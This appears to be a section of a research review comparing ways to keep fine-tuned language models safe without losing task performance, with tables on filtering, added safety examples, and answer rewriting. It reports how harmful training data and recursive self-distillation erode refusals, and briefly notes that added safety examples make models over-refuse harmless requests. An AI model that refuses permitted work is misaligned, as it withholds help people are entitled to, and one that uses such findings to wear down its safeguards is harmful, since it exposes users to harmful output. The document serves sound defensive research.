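Developers can keep more useful examples by removing less data, showing the filter some examples of the task, adding safety examples instead of removing anything, or rewriting risky answers. The evidence is strongest for adding safety examples. In tests on harmless data, an extra 1% of well-chosen safety examples made three models safer, and their task scores rarely changed by more than a point or so. Rewriting also did well, but only in small tests. Nobody has measured how most forms of selective removal affect task performance.

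### Removing less

Lowering the removal rate on Tulu 3 from 20% to 10% keeps about 94,000 more examples. But for Llama 3.2 1B, the attack success rate (ASR) then falls by only about 5 points instead of 8.

Reddy and colleagues released an online tool with SafeTulu that lets developers choose their own removal rate. Developers can also restrict the filter to certain collections, so a team working on multilingual data could filter only that part. A developer who cares about good writing could leave No Robots unfiltered, since it otherwise loses almost a third of its human-written answers.

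Reddy and colleagues also suggest filtering by type of harm. For a medical assistant, removing the examples closest to harmful health advice could also discard much of the sound advice in its fine-tuning data. A developer could instead keep every example whose closest unsafe answer is about health and filter the rest. That would protect the medical material, but it would also leave in any medical examples that weaken safety.

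Reddy and colleagues did not train models to test any of these options. Nobody has shown whether filtering by collection or by harm category protects task scores, or how much of the safety gain would remain. The researchers also suggest removing only the NuminaMath examples with failed tool runs and checking whether the ASR falls. If the ASR did not fall, developers could keep those examples without making the model less safe.

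Another option is to remove single tokens instead of whole examples. The method in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* uses two extra models to decide which tokens to remove. One is trained on harmful data and helps identify unsafe patterns, while the other is trained on task data and indicates what is useful. The developer has to train both before fine-tuning.

### Showing the filter the task

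SOT, the filter from *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment*, needs only 50 trusted examples from the task. It gives each training example a weight, and chooses the weights w to solve

minimise over w: (1 − λ) OT(P(w), Q) − λ OT(P(w), M).

P(w) is the weighted training data, Q is the 50 trusted examples and M is 5,000 harmful ones. OT is the optimal transport distance, the smallest total distance needed to move the weight from one set of examples to the other. The distance between two examples is greater when their hidden states are less similar. The researchers set λ to 0.5, so closeness to the task and distance from harm count equally.

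Each of the 50 trusted examples must receive the same share of the weight, so the objective is lowest when the training data has some weight near each one. This discourages the filter from dropping a whole part of the task, but it doesn't protect kinds of examples that are missing from the 50.

The researchers tested how much the trusted examples matter by replacing them with general safe data from BeaverTails, a collection of answers to mostly harmful questions. For Llama 3.1 8B trained on SlimOrca, the share of harmful replies rose from 19.7% to 54.3%, worse than the 42.6% for the full dataset. Answer quality fell from 3.895 to 3.816 on the scale from 1 to 5. That drop could be chance, but the rise in harmful replies is much too large to come from the choice of test requests.

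One likely reason is that the safe BeaverTails answers discuss the same subjects as the harmful conversations the researchers mixed into the training data, so a filter that looks for similar examples would favour those conversations. Changing the harmful reference data made little difference; 19.4% of replies were harmful and the quality score was 3.836.

Reweighting the examples without removing any worked less well than removal alone. It resulted in 37.7% harmful replies and a quality score of 3.745, compared with 20.5% and 3.834 for removal.

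With 10 to 50 trusted examples, SOT achieved nearly the best combined score for safety and quality. It also had a better combined score than full-data training when the dataset contained no harmful examples. This case matters most for useful data, but a combined score can hide a loss in task performance.

Trusted task examples don't guarantee good results. DSIR used as many as SOT and still caused large losses in sorting news stories. SOT also did badly on that task with Gemma 3 4B.

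### Adding safety examples

Another approach is to keep the whole dataset and add harmful requests paired with safe answers. SafeInstr, an early version of this method, adds pairs equal to 2% to 3% of the dataset's size. Shen and colleagues compared SafeInstr with SEAL on REDORCA, their contaminated dataset. The table gives win rates against the full-data baseline, which scores 50.

| Model | Method | SlimOrca (task) | Helpful and harmless dialogue | HEx-PHI (harmful requests) |
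|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | SafeInstr | 54.2 | 58.0 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | SEAL | 53.9 | 60.2 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Both | 53.9 | 67.2 | 77.3 |
| Merlinite 7B | SafeInstr | 53.6 | 64.4 | 62.9 |
| Merlinite 7B | SEAL | 55.8 | 76.7 | 61.5 |
| Merlinite 7B | Both | 53.8 | 76.4 | 64.9 |

SafeInstr did about as well as SEAL on the task without removing any fine-tuning examples. SEAL was safer in three of the four comparisons, and combining the two methods gave the best result on HEx-PHI for both models.

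The SOT paper tested SafeInstr on data that was 10% harmful, using Llama 3.1 8B on five tasks and Qwen3 8B on four. Compared with the full-data baseline, SafeInstr never lowered accuracy by more than 0.4 points or the quality rating by more than 0.01. But its attack success rate was still 25.6% to 68.4%, compared with 3.3% to 23.9% for SOT. A small number of safety examples probably can't offset hundreds of openly harmful ones, so contaminated data still needs filtering.

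On clean data, Shen and colleagues saw no advantage for SafeInstr and left it out of their results. Later studies suggest that the outcome depends on which safety examples the developer adds.

In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) added between 50 and 1,000 safety examples to 20,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. They first compared four kinds of safety example and found that refusals of harmful requests worked best. They then drew refusals evenly from different categories of harm. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for Llama 2 7B on SALAD-Bench, a set of harmful requests that includes attempts to get around a model's refusals. The ASR was about 58% without safety examples.

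| Safety examples added | Share of Alpaca data | Random choice | Refusals from every category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25% | 50.7 | 46.9 |
| 150 | 0.75% | 27.4 | 20.4 |
| 500 | 2.5% | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 7.1 | 6.3 |

Choosing the safety examples carefully helped most when there were few of them. With 500 or more, random examples did almost as well. However, the models refused more harmless requests as the number of safety examples grew.

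Pham and colleagues found little change in helpfulness as scored by a reward model, which estimates how much people would like an answer, but they did not measure accuracy on any task. Their Llama 2 7B was apparently the version without safety training, so the added examples may have taught it to refuse rather than preserved existing refusals. The method also made three models with safety training less harmful than random examples did, although the difference nearly disappeared for Mistral at 100 examples.

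Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, measured both safety and task performance on clean data. Their method looks for harmful requests that the model currently handles badly. It gives each request and response a refusal score, averaged over all the model's layers:

R = average of [cos(h, refusals) − cos(h, harmful answers)].

Here h is the hidden state at the end of the response, and the formula compares it with the average hidden states of 100 refusals and 100 harmful answers. It is much like LARF's risk score with the sign reversed. For each candidate, the method computes

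gap = R(safe answer in the dataset) − R(model's own answer).

A large gap means the model's own answer is much less like a refusal than the safe answer, so the model can learn from the example. If the model already refuses the request, the gap is small.

The researchers fine-tuned three models on seven tasks and added 1% safety examples, about 70 to 100 for each task. These came from BeaverTails or Aegis, another safety dataset. The table gives the ASR in percent, averaged over the seven tasks and three sets of harmful requests.

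| Model | Task data only | Random BeaverTails | DataRx, BeaverTails | Random Aegis | DataRx, Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.2 | 59.2 | 13.7 | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.1 | 50.1 | 12.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.8 | 88.3 | 62.4 | 37.8 | 30.0 |

Random BeaverTails examples made all three models less safe, so a developer can't rely on a dataset's safety label. Choosing the longest answers was also harmful, raising Llama 3's attack success rate (ASR) to 53.7% even with Aegis, perhaps because long answers are less likely to be plain refusals.

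The next table shows how many points each task score changed when DataRx added BeaverTails examples. The scores measure accuracy, except for translation, where a program rates the quality.

| Task | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +0.3 | −0.4 | −3.2 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | +0.3 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | −0.2 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
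| WinoGrande (common sense) | −0.8 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | −1.0 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Magicoder (programming) | −0.6 | −1.2 | +1.2 |
| DocBlocks (translation into Chinese) | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

The only change above 1.2 points was Mistral's loss on GSM8K. Mistral also scored below its GSM8K baseline with every other method of adding safety examples, and the average loss across all 14 versions was 2.2 points. The loss may be real, but all 14 comparisons use the same baseline, so a single baseline run that scored high by chance could explain it.

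The Aegis results are less reliable evidence about task performance. For both Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, six of the seven DataRx task scores are identical to two decimal places whether the safety examples came from Aegis or BeaverTails. Such a close match is very unlikely between separately trained models and suggests a copying error.

The safety gain also varied by task. With Aegis, DataRx lowered Mistral's ASR from 90.3% to 19.0% after training on GSM8K, but only from 81.9% to 68.3% after training on programming tasks. In further tests with GSM8K, the safer models generally also refused more harmless requests, and adding a larger share of safety examples sometimes raised the ASR.

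Companies rarely publish the data they used for safety training, so a developer without a good safety dataset could have the model create one. *GR-SAP* (2026) describes generating requests, recording how the model answers them before fine-tuning, and mixing these examples with the task data. The examples can only be as safe as the original model's answers.

A much larger share of safety data may be appropriate in a specialist field. Shi and colleagues, for example, mixed equal amounts of safety data and unscreened medical answers.

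### Rewriting answers in the model's own style

Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, keep every prompt but replace the answers. They show the model each prompt with its original answer as a reference, ask it to write its own response, and then fine-tune it on those responses.

The model already assigns fairly high probability to its own wording, so training on answers it has rewritten should change its parameters less. Yang and colleagues measured a smaller change when more of the answers were rewritten. Rewriting should also lower some risk scores, particularly the compliance shift, which compares the dataset's answer with the model's own.

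The main tests used Llama 2 7B Chat. The table compares training on the original answers with training on rewritten ones. The attack success rate (ASR) was measured on harmful requests with an added string of characters, and was 11.2% before fine-tuning. OpenFunctions tests whether a model can call software tools correctly.

| Training data | Task score, original (%) | Task score, rewritten (%) | ASR, original (%) | ASR, rewritten (%) |
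|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFunctions | 34.8 | 36.6 | 12.7 | 5.6 |
| GSM8K | 31.9 | 34.4 | 45.2 | 34.4 |
| Magicoder | 18.9 | 18.3 | 16.3 | 11.3 |
| Alpaca | – | – | 47.3 | 13.8 |
| Dolly | – | – | 73.5 | 27.3 |
| LIMA | – | – | 41.9 | 21.9 |

Rewriting lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on every dataset, and by more than 45 points on Dolly. The test detected refusals by their wording, so it could have counted some harmful replies as safe. Task scores barely changed. The loss on Magicoder equals one programming problem, and the gain on OpenFunctions is probably two questions.

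Llama 3 8B gave a similar result on OpenFunctions. Its task score was 42.9% with the original answers and 43.8% with the rewritten ones, while the attack success rate fell from 20.2% to 3.8%.

These scores don't show that rewriting keeps expert content. For mathematics, Yang and colleagues compared the final number in each rewritten answer with the original, and kept the original answer if they differed. This check catches a wrong result but not a missing step or a faulty explanation. It probably also keeps the original answers to the problems the model finds hardest, which may be the ones it would learn most from, and any safety risk in those answers remains.

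A long legal or medical answer has no single result to compare with the reference answer. A model that rewrites a pharmacist's answer could leave out an exception, change a dose or replace specific advice with a suggestion to see a doctor. The reference answer makes such errors less likely, but only an expert could reliably check for them.

In Shi and colleagues' medical experiment, the models learned about as well from rewritten answers as from the doctors' originals, but a far more capable model did the rewriting and clinicians checked much of it. A small model that rewrites its own training data has neither advantage.

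Yang and colleagues rewrote whole datasets, not just flagged examples. When they mixed original and rewritten answers, safety and general performance improved as the rewritten share grew. Rewriting only the flagged 20% might bring more than a fifth of the benefit if those examples cause most of the damage, and it would leave the other answers unchanged. No published study seems to have tested this.

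Developers should also be careful about repeating the process. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) found that many rounds of a related kind of training on a model's own outputs can weaken refusals, although this did not happen with randomly chosen harmless prompts.

Rewriting the safety examples has had mixed results. In the DataRx experiments, having the model rewrite the safe answers lowered the average attack success rate for all three models when the examples came from BeaverTails, but raised it for all three when they came from Aegis. Rewriting may improve poor safety examples but weaken good ones.

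### Comparing the four approaches

The table applies each approach to a clean dataset of 10,000 examples.

| Approach | Examples removed | What the developer needs | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 10% instead of 20% | 1,000 instead of 2,000 | Risk scores for the dataset | More of the risky examples stay in |
| Show the filter the task, as in SOT | 2,000 | About 50 trusted task examples and a set of harmful ones | The trusted examples may miss part of the task |
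| Add safety examples | None | About 100 to 300 good safety examples | Poor examples reduce safety, and too many can cause over-refusal |
| Rewrite the answers | None | Up to 10,000 rewritten answers and a way to check them | Expert details may disappear |

For a small, clean set of expert answers, adding safety examples is the most cautious option because it leaves the experts' work unchanged. It is also easy to test, since a developer can train with and without about 100 extra examples and compare safety and task scores. Rewriting examples suits tasks where a program can check the answers, such as mathematics or code.

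Developers should first remove any openly harmful material from the dataset. To filter the rest, a method that takes the task into account is better than one that compares examples only with harmful answers. Developers can then add safety examples to the remaining data.
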